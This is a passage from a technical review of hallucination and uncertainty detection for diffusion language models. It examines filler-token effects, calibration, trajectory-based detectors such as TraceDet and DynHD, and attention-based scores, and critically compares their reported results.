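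$$\frac{5 \times 1.2 + 59 \times 0.02}{64} = 0.112, \qquad \frac{30 \times 0.2 + 34 \times 0.02}{64} = 0.104$$

Without filler, the means are 1.2 for the doubtful 5-token answer and 0.2 for the confident 30-token answer. If the doubtful answer had only 4 tokens, its mean over 64 positions would be 0.094, and it would appear less uncertain than the confident one. The score also depends on the number of positions, a setting unrelated to the answer. With 128 positions, the means for the 5-token and 30-token answers fall to 0.066 and 0.062.

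A left-to-right model doesn't have this problem because it stops after the first end-of-text token. The trajectory scores of Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid most of it by leaving out blocks that contain no text. But their formulas average over every position in the remaining blocks, so the average for a 5-token answer in a block of 32 would still include 27 filler tokens. Filler may also help explain why Hemmat and colleagues found that entropy was better at locating false tokens than at identifying false answers.

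Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DynHD*, identify filler as a weakness of earlier hallucination detectors for diffusion models. When they averaged entropy over all positions, its course over the denoising steps looked much the same for right and wrong answers. Their correction has two parts:

1. At each step, the program ignores positions that hold end-of-text or padding tokens, boundary markers or nothing at all. It keeps punctuation and function words.
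2. For the remaining positions, it records the mean entropy, the highest entropy, and the mean of the k highest entropies. The last two keep one doubtful name from disappearing among many easy words.

These three values from every step are the input to a detector trained on labelled answers. To measure what the first part contributes, Qian and colleagues removed the filter and left the rest of the method in place. The table gives AUROC in per cent, for runs with 128 and 64 denoising steps:

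| Dataset and steps | LLaDA, with filter | LLaDA, without | Dream, with filter | Dream, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 128 | 86.6 | 74.8 | 87.2 | 75.4 |
| TriviaQA, 64 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 72.1 |
| HotpotQA, 128 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
| HotpotQA, 64 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 74.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, 128 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, 64 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 |

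The AUROC falls in all twelve settings, by 7 to 13 points. One figure is uncertain, because the main comparison in the same paper gives 81.2 instead of 84.2 for LLaDA on CommonsenseQA with 64 steps. If 81.2 is correct, the fall there is 4.6 points instead of 7.6. Each test set has only 300 questions, but chance is unlikely to produce a fall in every setting.

Besides diluting the mean, filler tokens probably also disturb the other two values or what the detector learns from them. When Qian and colleagues left out the mean entropy but kept the filter, the AUROC fell by 3 to 8 points. In every setting, it fell further without the filter. A position may have high entropy while the network's predictions are split between ending the answer there and continuing it. If the position holds an end-of-text token at that step, it can raise the highest entropy without pointing to a false name or date.

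The ablation tested a trained detector, so it does not show how much a simple average would gain from the same filter. Still, filtering needs no extra network passes and removes the dependence on output length. The first end-of-text token may be worth keeping, because doubt about whether an answer is complete can be informative, but the tokens after it add no information about the answer.

### What rescaling hides about calibration

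Inflated confidences make a score badly calibrated, even if it ranks answers well. But the calibration results of Vazhentsev and colleagues cannot reveal the inflation, because the researchers first rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset. If u is an answer's uncertainty, its rescaled confidence is

$$c = 1 - \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

where u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest uncertainties in the dataset. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing in this formula, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. For example, uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same confidences as 1, 2 and 3. The rescaling therefore erases both a constant excess from the selection effect and the narrow range caused by a threshold. The lower mean ECE of commitment probability (0.14, against 0.19 for final-step sequence probability)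 does not show that a raw commitment probability of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right.

The result also depends on the answers with the minimum and maximum uncertainty. Suppose nine answers have uncertainties between 1 and 2, and a tenth has 11. The nine all get confidences between 0.9 and 1, even if half of them are wrong. Without the tenth answer, their confidences would be spread from 0 to 1. In practice, new answers arrive one at a time, so a system would have to take the minimum and maximum from earlier answers.

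In these results, good ranking often comes with high ECE. KLE, which compares several sampled answers, has a mean PRR of 0.36 on LLaDA-1.5, and TAD, a detector trained on labelled answers, has 0.37. Both rank answers better than commitment probability, at 0.33, but their mean ECEs of 0.26 and 0.27 are among the worst in the comparison. Commitment probability also ranks answers better on TriviaQA than on GSM8k, although its ECE is far worse on TriviaQA.

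Rescaling scores with labelled examples can correct their level but does not change how they rank the answers. Yadav and colleagues used it to reduce LLaDA's ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 on questions with typing errors, but the AUROC stayed at 0.575. A method can change the ranking only by changing the answers or the information that goes into the score.

### Changing the commitment rule

BayesER, Jiang and Park's method, changes both the order of commitment and the recorded confidences. It makes many slightly different copies of the network and checks whether they agree. To create them, the researchers attach small adjustable matrices to some of the network's layers. At first these matrices have no effect. The researchers then use training data to estimate how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the matrices, and draw random changes that are smaller where the predictions are more sensitive.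 The released model stays at the centre of this distribution, so no fine-tuning is involved. Each denoising step then works as follows:

1. The program runs the original network to find the likeliest candidate tokens at each masked position. It then runs the altered copies and averages their probabilities for those candidates.
2. It counts the positions whose averaged confidence reaches a threshold. This sets how many tokens to commit, with a minimum of one.
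3. It commits that many positions, choosing those whose averaged distributions have the lowest entropy.

Averaging should weaken the selection effect. In the example with ten open positions, averaging ten independent estimates would reduce the error from 0.1 to about 0.03, so the highest confidence would average 0.75 instead of 0.85. The real benefit must be smaller because the copies share most of their weights and therefore many of their errors.

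Jiang and Park compared BayesER on Dream with the threshold rule and with a version that only changes the order, committing the positions with the lowest ordinary entropy first. The BayesER columns show the setting with the best calibration, except on MATH500, where they show the one with the best accuracy:

| Task | ECE, threshold | ECE, entropy order only | ECE, BayesER | Accuracy, threshold | Accuracy, BayesER |
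|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.163 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.202 | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| MATH500 | 0.455 | 0.463 | 0.427 | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Countdown | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.257 | 18.9% | 27.8% |

On MBPP, changing only the decoding order leaves the ECE almost the same, so BayesER's improvement must come mainly from averaging over the copies. The implied mean confidence falls from about 0.87 to 0.73, while accuracy barely changes. Another setting kept accuracy at 57.5 per cent and reduced the ECE to 0.235. On GSM8K, by contrast, most of the improvement comes from the simpler entropy order. It also raises accuracy by two points, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

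HumanEval is a useful test because Jiang and Park reused the distribution they had estimated for MBPP. The ECE still fell by a third. But with ten copies, the extra network passes increased the HumanEval run time from 13 minutes for the threshold rule to between 17 and 53 minutes, depending on the settings.

Jiang and Park's main results include no AUROC or PRR, so they do not directly show whether BayesER is better at identifying wrong answers. They do include the Brier score, the mean squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which depends on both calibration and ranking. On MBPP, the Brier score fell by 0.063, from 0.319 to 0.256, and a 0.059 fall in the square of the ECE accounts for nearly all of that. By this rough estimate, BayesER improved calibration on MBPP but did little to improve ranking.

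## What is lost when only one step is examined

A commitment probability comes from the one step at which the sampler kept a token, so it does not show which tokens the network ranked first in that position at earlier steps. The network already computes those earlier predictions during generation. At every denoising step, a program can take the tokens committed so far, fill each open position with its most probable token, and get a complete intermediate answer. If that answer keeps changing, the changes may indicate uncertainty that a single probability does not show.

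### Three routes to a wrong answer

Chang and colleagues describe three patterns in the wrong answers of diffusion models. In the first, which they call interleaving, true and false content both appear during the run. A model was asked whether a professor's university is public or private. Its intermediate answers were "public", "Public", "private" and "private", and it returned "private", which was wrong. When asked which Northern Irish football team a player had belonged to, it moved from the correct answer, "Distillery F.C", to "Newington Youth F.C."

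Other runs pass through several wrong guesses. The lead actor of the comedy series *Life's Too Short* is Warwick Davis, but the intermediate answer was "Hugh Mack" at step 40, "Tom F." at step 43 and "Tom Hardy" at step 64.

In a persistent error, the model gives the same wrong answer from start to finish. When asked which city was the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, one model answered "Philadelphia" instead of New York at steps 8, 31 and 59 and in its output.

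If the wrong answer "Philadelphia" persists through every step, a score that counts changes will be the same as for a right answer that was stable throughout. Probabilities can still help if "Philadelphia" led at every step with a low probability, say 0.4. If it led with 0.95, neither kind of score would flag the error.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the patterns with single cases and give no counts, so the share of errors that are persistent is unclear. Some of the changes also have little to do with facts. When asked which hill of Rome the Caesars lived on, a model had the correct name, "Palatine", at two of the steps shown, but garbled it while assembling the tokens, producing "Pal Hill Hill" and finally "Palat Hill".

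### Right answers that disappear

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, measured how often a diffusion model has the right answer at some step but returns a wrong one. They checked the intermediate answers of LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 on four sets of mathematics problems. These are the results for LLaDA with outputs of 128 tokens:

| Task | Right at the end | Right at some step |
|---|---|---|
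| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 27.4% | 40.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.3% | 28.1% |

In one run, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but ended with the wrong answer, 2. With longer outputs, the gap on GSM8K shrinks to 2.1 points at 512 tokens, but on MATH500 it stays above 11 points.

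The figures in the right-hand column are higher than the model could have delivered, because a run that drifts through many numbers may hit the right one by luck, and picking out the right step requires knowing the answer. Wang and colleagues tried taking a vote over the answers at each step, with exponentially more weight on later steps. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5 to 70.1 per cent, a small part of the 12-point gap. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 68.0 per cent. Intermediate answers therefore do little to correct the output, though they may still show which outputs to distrust.

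For that purpose, Wang and colleagues define temporal semantic entropy. A program groups the intermediate answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If 48 of 64 steps give the answer 25, the other 16 give the answer 2, and all steps count equally, the entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56. If every step gave "Philadelphia", the entropy would be 0. Right answers generally had lower entropy than wrong ones, but the paper reports no AUROC, which makes the measure hard to compare with other scores.

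They also used low temporal semantic entropy as a training reward. This raised LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown by an average of 24.7 points without an answer key. But the reward favours stable answers whether or not they are right, so the measure may be less useful for flagging errors in a model trained this way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Detectors trained on the entropy record

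TraceDet, the detector that Chang and colleagues built, uses the entropies from the whole run and ignores the text. It works in three stages:

1. A program records the entropy at every position and every denoising step.
2. A small Transformer network takes this record, together with the step numbers, and gives each step a probability of being selected. The program then draws the selection at random from these probabilities and sets the entropies of all other steps to zero.
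3. The program averages what remains over time, and a second small network turns the average into a probability that the answer is false.

Both networks learn together from labelled answers. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{t} \left[ p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{\tau} + (1 - p_t) \ln \frac{1 - p_t}{1 - \tau} \right]$$

where the first term penalizes wrong classifications, p_t is the selection probability of step t, τ is the intended share of steps, and β sets the balance. The sum is zero when every p_t equals τ. Training therefore moves a step's probability away from τ only if this improves the classification enough. Without the penalty, the detector could simply keep every step. Values of τ between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best, which means keeping about 13 to 19 of 64 steps.

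Chang and colleagues also tested a plain average of the entropies over all steps and a version of the detector without selection. The figures are mean AUROCs in per cent over three datasets and two step counts:

| Model | Averaged entropy | Trained on all steps | TraceDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 62.8 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Dream | 65.3 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled answers. Selecting steps adds 2.9 points on LLaDA and 2.4 on Dream. These gains are small for test sets of 200 questions, but selection helped in 11 of the 12 settings, so the effect is probably real.

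Unlike TraceDet, DynHD compares an answer's entropy at each step with a predicted reference. Much of its accuracy comes from filtering out filler tokens. Qian and colleagues observed that after this filtering, the entropy of right answers tends to fall steadily, while that of wrong answers stalls late in the run or rises again. The normal course varies from question to question, so they train a generator, using only right answers, to predict the entropy at each step from the question. A second network compares the observed values with this reference, and extra terms in its loss penalize deviation from the reference for right answers and closeness to it for wrong ones.

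DynHD's mean AUROC is 84.2 per cent on LLaDA and 84.3 per cent on Dream, but its lead over TraceDet is not from a like-for-like test. Qian and colleagues probably copied Chang and colleagues' figures for TraceDet and the older methods instead of running those methods on their own questions, since the two sets of figures match to the decimal.

Neither detector uses the meaning of the intermediate answers, so they can detect a switch from "public" to "private" only if the entropies also change. *DeMTS* (2026) describes a newer detector that keeps entropy as its main signal but adds a second record of the context at each step.

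### TRE, a score without training

*TRE* proposes a score that needs no labelled answers. It adds up the entropies of tokens at the moment of their commitment and gives later steps more weight:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \in N_t} H_t(i)$$

N_t is the set of positions that the sampler commits at step t, and H_t(i) is the entropy at position i. Later steps get more weight because, in plots for LLaDA and Dream, right and wrong answers differ little until near the end of the run. This is plausible for a sampler that commits easy tokens first and leaves doubtful names until last. But if the sampler commits "Sydney" at step 2 of 4, the uncertainty about Australia's capital gets only half weight.

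The reported mean AUROCs are 82.7 per cent on LLaDA and 81.1 per cent on Dream, which would put a simple formula level with or ahead of TraceDet. There are several reasons for caution:

- The figures for TraceDet and the other baselines are again identical to those of Chang and colleagues, although the preprint describes a different sample of questions and a different judge, GPT-4o mini.
- The judge examined every apparently wrong answer twice, and the researchers discarded those on which its verdicts differed. This removes borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to classify.
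- TRE is a sum, so long answers tend to score higher. The preprint does not test how well length alone would do.
- It leaves out DynHD on the ground that the code was not public, although three of TRE's four authors also wrote the DynHD paper.

The preprint's comparisons between versions of the score are more trustworthy because they use the same answers. In these comparisons, the time weights hardly matter. Replacing them with equal weights lowers the AUROC on LLaDA from 82.2 to 81.1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 85.6 to 85.1 on HotpotQA, and leaves it unchanged on CommonsenseQA. The choice of positions appears to matter much more, since late-step entropy over all positions reaches only 64.0 per cent on TriviaQA. However, that version seems to average the entropies instead of adding them, which may explain part of the 18-point difference.

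The finding that entropy is most informative at commitment still stands, and it agrees with the results of Vazhentsev and colleagues for commitment probability. The AUROCs above 80 per cent need to be confirmed in a test where all methods score the same answers.

### Counting changes and disagreement

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested simpler measures of how a run unfolds. The number of steps is the number of network passes the sampler needed, which tends to be higher for hard answers. Token changes count how often the top prediction at a position differs from one step to the next, divided by the answer's length L. Disagreement is the average difference in meaning between the intermediate answers and the final one:

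$$u_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{t,i} \neq \hat{y}_{t+1,i}\right], \qquad u_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\hat{y}_t, y)$$

Here ŷ_t is the intermediate answer at step t (counting in the order of generation), y is the final answer, and D is their difference in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate model, RoBERTa-large, rates how similar the two answers are.

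Suppose the model's answers about the professor's university over four steps were "public", "Public", "private" and "private". The token changes twice, but the first change only capitalizes a letter, which disagreement ignores. If D is 1 when the meaning differs and 0 otherwise, disagreement is 0.5, because two of the four answers differ in meaning from the final answer, "private".

The mean PRRs over the eight datasets are modest:

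| Model | Token changes | Number of steps | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dream | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| ReFusion | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

These values are all below those of commitment probability. Multiple-choice questions usually take only one step, so there is nothing to compare. Dream is an exception, with a PRR of 0.71 for disagreement on MMLU. Without MMLU, Dream's mean PRR for disagreement falls to 0.31.

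Disagreement is close to useless on GSM8K, where its PRR lies between −0.09 and 0.09 on all four models, even though Wang and colleagues found that answers to the same kind of problem often change. The likely reason for the difference is that they compared only the final results, while disagreement compares whole texts. Early in a run, most of a worked solution is missing, so the intermediate text differs from the final one whether or not the result is right. It would be easy to test whether extracting the number at each step and measuring disagreement on that alone works better.

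The number of steps does better on GSM8K, with PRRs from 0.28 to 0.39. But longer solutions take more steps, so length may again explain part of this result.

### What the theorem does and does not establish

Vazhentsev and colleagues support the disagreement score with a theorem. It states that expected disagreement is at most the masked diffusion training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[u_{\text{dis}}(x, y)\right] \leq \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

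The proof assumes that the network's predictions match the true distribution for every partly masked text. It also assumes that D is exactly 1 when two answers differ in meaning and 0 when they do not, and that each intermediate answer is the most probable complete answer given the visible tokens. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the most probable answer at some step has probability p, it differs from the true answer with probability 1 − p.
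2. For any probability, 1 − p is at most −ln p. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most the expected negative log-probability of the complete answer.
3. That quantity is at most the sum of the expected negative log-probabilities at the masked positions, because treating positions separately can only add uncertainty.
4. This sum is the training loss at that step multiplied by the share of masked tokens, which is at most 1. Averaging over all steps gives the result.

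If the predictions do not match the true distribution, the bound grows by the average size of the mismatch, which nobody can measure because the true distribution is unknown.

The theorem concerns an average over the data, so it implies very little about a single answer. A score of 0 for every answer would also satisfy it. The theorem does not imply that wrong answers have more disagreement than right ones, which must be true for disagreement to work as an uncertainty score.

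The bound is also often uninformative, because disagreement can never exceed 1 while the loss is summed over all the tokens of an answer. Twenty tokens with a loss of 0.1 each already give a total of 2, so the inequality holds automatically. The bound restricts disagreement only when the loss is low, which is when there is least to worry about.

The theorem also differs from practice in two ways. In the theorem, y is a true answer from the data with random tokens masked, whereas a detector has only the model's own answer and the steps that led to it. A real program also picks the top token at each position separately, which can produce combinations such as "New Angeles" that are not the most probable complete answer. Nor does the theorem rule out a persistent error. When the model keeps answering "Philadelphia", the disagreement is 0 and the loss on "New York" may be large, but the inequality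 still holds. Vazhentsev and colleagues present the result as motivation and rely on experiments to test whether the score is useful.

### The re-test of the trained detectors

The same study compared TraceDet and DynHD with commitment probability on the same answers. Both detectors trained on 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset, or 500 for GSM8K and XSum, and then scored other questions from the same dataset. These are the mean PRRs:

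| Model | TraceDet | DynHD | Commitment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Dream | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ReFusion | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Averaged over the four models, each detector scores about 0.32, while commitment probability scores 0.33 and needs no training. The comparison favours the detectors, because Vazhentsev and colleagues expect them to do worse on a dataset they were not trained on.

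The averages hide large differences. On DiffusionGemma's mathematics answers, TraceDet and DynHD both score 0.56, compared with 0.25 for commitment probability, but the untrained trajectory log-probability scores 0.55. On the same model's dialogue summaries, TraceDet falls to −0.12 and DynHD to −0.19, while commitment probability scores 0.15.

These results are compatible with the high AUROCs in the original papers, which compared their detectors with perplexity and averaged entropy rather than commitment probability, a much stronger baseline. The re-test also includes translation and summarization, which the detectors were not designed for.

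The re-test may be unfair to the detectors in one respect. The original experiments recorded 64 or 128 steps per answer. In the re-test, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream produced five-token outputs on TriviaQA, so the detectors had at most five steps to learn from and DynHD had hardly any filler to remove. DynHD has a PRR of 0.30 on LLaDA-1.5's TriviaQA answers, against 0.43 for commitment probability. It might do better with longer runs, but people who use diffusion for its speed will want short ones.

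### Combining likelihood and disagreement

D-CoCoA, the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend, multiplies a likelihood score by disagreement. It adapts CoCoA, replacing the sampled answers with the intermediate answers of a single run. There are two versions:

$$u_{\text{local}} = u_{\text{commit}} \cdot u_{\text{dis, block}}, \qquad u_{\text{global}} = u_{\text{MCNLL, norm}} \cdot u_{\text{steps}} \cdot u_{\text{dis, full}}$$

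The local version multiplies the mean negative log commitment probability by the disagreement within each block, averaged over blocks. The global version uses the masked-likelihood estimate divided by length, the number of steps, and the disagreement over the whole text. On DiffusionGemma, commitment probability replaces the estimate. The table compares their mean PRRs with commitment probability alone and with KLE, which needs several sampled answers:

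| Model | Commitment probability | D-CoCoA, local | D-CoCoA, global | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Dream | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ReFusion | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The local version clearly helps on Dream, where it raises the PRR from 0.40 to 0.55 on translation from French and from 0.52 to 0.78 on MMLU. On the other three models, it changes the mean PRR by 0.02 or less, which is too little to treat as a real difference without error bars. The global version leads on DiffusionGemma in PRR but not in mean AUROC, where it scores 0.631 against 0.635 for commitment probability.

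Multiplying by disagreement worsens results on mathematics for three of the four models. On DiffusionGemma's GSM8K answers, it cuts the PRR of commitment probability from 0.25 to 0.03. This is expected, since disagreement carries almost no information about worked solutions.

Multiplying commitment by disagreement can also hide persistent errors. If "Philadelphia" leads at every step with a probability of 0.4, its commitment score is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, a useful warning. But disagreement is close to 0, so the product is too. A weighted sum would preserve the warning, though Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report one.

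The local version adds little compute because it needs no extra passes of the diffusion model, only one comparison per step by the much smaller RoBERTa. On LLaDA-1.5, it adds about 0.2 trillion arithmetic operations per TriviaQA answer, compared with 95 trillion for KLE, and 3.9 trillion per GSM8K answer, compared with 1,870 trillion. The global version needs more compute because the masked-likelihood estimate takes 16 extra passes. On LLaDA-1.5, these passes do not improve the mean PRR, which is still 0.33 when commitment probability replaces the estimate.

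Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a hybrid on LLaDA-1.5 that averages the disagreement within the run with the disagreement between the answer and a newly sampled one. Generating this second answer takes more computation, but it raised the mean PRR from 0.35 to 0.37 and the PRR on GSM8K from 0.23 to 0.31.

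## Why attention-based scores depend on left-to-right order

Attention weights show which tokens a network drew on to make its predictions. Several uncertainty scores for left-to-right models assume that these weights look different when an answer is false. On diffusion models, two scores that apply a fixed formula to the weights rank answers only slightly better than chance. A classifier that learns from labelled answers which weights matter does much better, so the formulas seem to be most of the problem.

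### Attention weights and the causal mask

In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token i to token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j. In a left-to-right model, it is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i$$

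where q and k are the query and key vectors and d is their length. The network then updates token i with a weighted average of the values. Each layer contains several heads, which do this calculation side by side with different queries and keys.

The rule that sets all weights to later tokens to zero is the causal mask. (It has nothing to do with the mask symbol of a diffusion model.) LLaDA and Dream have no causal mask, so the sum runs over all positions and any token can attend to any other. With two tokens, the weights might look like this, where each row belongs to the token that attends and adds up to 1:

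$$A_{\text{causal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{bidirectional}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.7 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

### The log-determinant score

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on the determinant of the attention matrix. The paper observes that a model that states a falsehood often gives the correct version in other samples, and infers that the model's internal state should reflect the difference. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, a single number that the paper takes to capture how the tokens interact.

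The causal mask makes this number easy to compute. All entries above the diagonal are zero, so the matrix is triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Its logarithm is therefore

$$\ln \det A = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln a_{jj}$$

for a prompt and answer with m tokens in total. Sriramanan and colleagues divide the sum by m, so that long texts do not automatically get extreme values, and combine the results of all heads in a layer. Computing the score for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per example.

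The diagonal entries are each token's attention weight on itself, so *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the score as a measure of "self-focus". In this interpretation, high self-attention suggests that the model is building coherently on its previous reasoning, and low self-attention may indicate a hallucination.

On passages with human-marked errors, the score reached an AUROC of 72 per cent with Llama-2-7B, compared with 53 to 57 per cent for perplexity and entropy. It was weaker on news summaries, at 54 to 64 per cent. The results also varied widely between layers, and the published figures come from different layers in different models.

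For the causal matrix above, the determinant is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its logarithm is −0.51. For the bidirectional matrix, the determinant is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.30, which has no real logarithm. Because each row adds up to 1, the determinant of any two-token attention matrix is a₁₁ + a₂₂ − 1, so it is negative whenever the two self-attention weights add up to less than 1. If both weights are 0.5, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

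The code in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* adds up the logarithms of the diagonal entries, averages over the heads and reverses the sign, without calculating a determinant. For the bidirectional matrix, this gives −(ln 0.3 + ln 0.4) = 2.12. The score looks ordinary and the program raises no error, but the result is no longer a log-determinant, because the weights off the diagonal also affect the determinant and the calculation leaves them out.

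Removing the causal mask also changes the scale of a token's attention weight on itself, a_jj. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens. In a left-to-right model, a_jj is 1/j for the token at position j, while in a bidirectional model it is 1/m for every token, where m is the total number of tokens. For 100 tokens, the average of −ln a_jj is 3.64 with the causal mask and 4.61 without it. Adding 50 positions for filler tokens raises the bidirectional figure to 5.01, though the answer is the same.

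The LM-Polygraph version differs from the original in two other ways that could affect its scores on any model. It sums over tokens instead of averaging, so longer texts get higher uncertainty, and by default the sum includes the prompt. It uses the middle layer unless the user chooses another, whereas the published result for Llama-2-7B comes from layer 21 of 32.

One way to make the matrix triangular again is to feed the finished text to a left-to-right model and use that model's attention. Sriramanan and colleagues do this when they have no access to the model that wrote the text. When they used Llama-2-7B to process summaries from four other models, the AUROC was 58 per cent overall. For a diffusion model's answers, this method would have the same drawback as GPT-2's perplexity, since the left-to-right model's attention contains no information about how the diffusion model generated the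 text.

### Attention sinks

Later work on left-to-right models used the same matrices more effectively. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) replaces the determinant with the largest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the parts of a network are connected. A detector trained on these eigenvalues predicted errors better than the log-determinant did. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the eigenvalues to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from many others. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a token's strength as a sink, minus its attention to itself.

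That correspondence depends on the causal mask as well. A Laplacian built from a triangular matrix is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and each corresponds to one token. Without the mask, every eigenvalue depends on all the weights. Some may be complex numbers, which cannot be sorted from largest to smallest.

Sinks could still exist in a diffusion model, but they would need a different measure. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to, which makes it a natural sink. In LLaDA, every position can attend to every other, so a sink could form anywhere and could move when the sampler replaces a mask symbol with a token.

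Mask symbols also make attention harder to interpret. Early in a run, they fill most of the answer and all enter the network as the same symbol, so attention to them may only distract from the prompt. In deeper layers, however, the network's internal state at a masked position may already contain a tentative prediction, and attending to that could be useful. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 22 methods designed for left-to-right models, but none were based on attention sinks.

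### Lookback Lens

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own text. They focus on tasks in which the prompt contains the facts, such as summarizing an article. They hypothesize that a model is more likely to invent details when it attends to what it has already written instead of the source.

For each head and each new token, they compare the average weight on the N prompt tokens with the average weight on the t − 1 tokens generated so far:

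$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{\bar{A}_t(\text{prompt})}{\bar{A}_t(\text{prompt}) + \bar{A}_t(\text{new})}$$

A ratio near 1 means the head attends mainly to the prompt. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and train a linear classifier on the averages to predict whether that stretch contains a hallucination. The classifier learns a separate weight for each head, so the method does not assume that every head should attend to the prompt.

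On stretches of text that GPT-4o had labelled as true or false, the classifier's AUROC was 89 to 91 per cent when training and test data came from the same task. A classifier trained on question answering still reached 85 per cent on summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 82 per cent on question answering. When the classifier judged fixed windows of eight tokens instead, its AUROC on the other task was only 66 per cent.

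The formula needs a clear answer to which tokens the model has already generated. In a left-to-right model, these are the tokens to the left. Take the masked model that committed "City" first, then "York" and finally "New". When it commits "York", suppose the ten prompt tokens receive half of the attention, or 0.05 each. The masked position of "New" receives 0.05, the position of "York" itself 0.15, and "City" 0.30. There are at least three ways to compute the ratio:

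| What counts as new text | Average weight on it | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Positions to the left ("New", still masked) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Tokens already committed ("City") | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| All three answer positions | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The second version is closest to the original idea because "City" is the only text the model has written so far. A program written for a left-to-right model would use the first version and measure attention to an empty position. If it read the attention at the final step instead, it would measure attention to "New", which the model had not yet written when it chose "York".

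Attention to the prompt is also harder to interpret. With a causal mask, the internal state at a prompt token cannot depend on the answer. In LLaDA, prompt tokens can attend to the answer, so a head that attends to the prompt may be picking up information about the answer that is now contained in the prompt tokens' states.

A program must also read the right row of the attention matrix. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour in new models, points out that in a left-to-right model, the query that produces a token comes from the position before it. Dream's outputs are shifted by one position in the same way, but LLaDA's are not, so the same program would read the wrong row for one of the two.

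### RAUQ

RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) combines attention with token probabilities. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024), which introduced the trained detector TAD, shows the reasoning behind this most clearly. If a left-to-right model makes an uncertain claim early in an answer, it generates the later tokens as if that claim were true. Those tokens may then be wrong but highly probable, so a good score for them should include the uncertainty of the earlier claim.

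LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* does this in three steps:

1. In each of the middle layers, the program finds the head that gives the most attention, on average, to the immediately preceding token.
2. It sets the confidence of the first token to its probability, c₁ = p₁. For every later token, it mixes the token's own probability with the confidence of the token before it:

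$$c_j = \alpha\, p_j + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{j,\,j-1}\, c_{j-1}$$

3. It averages −ln c_j over the answer and keeps the highest result from any layer.

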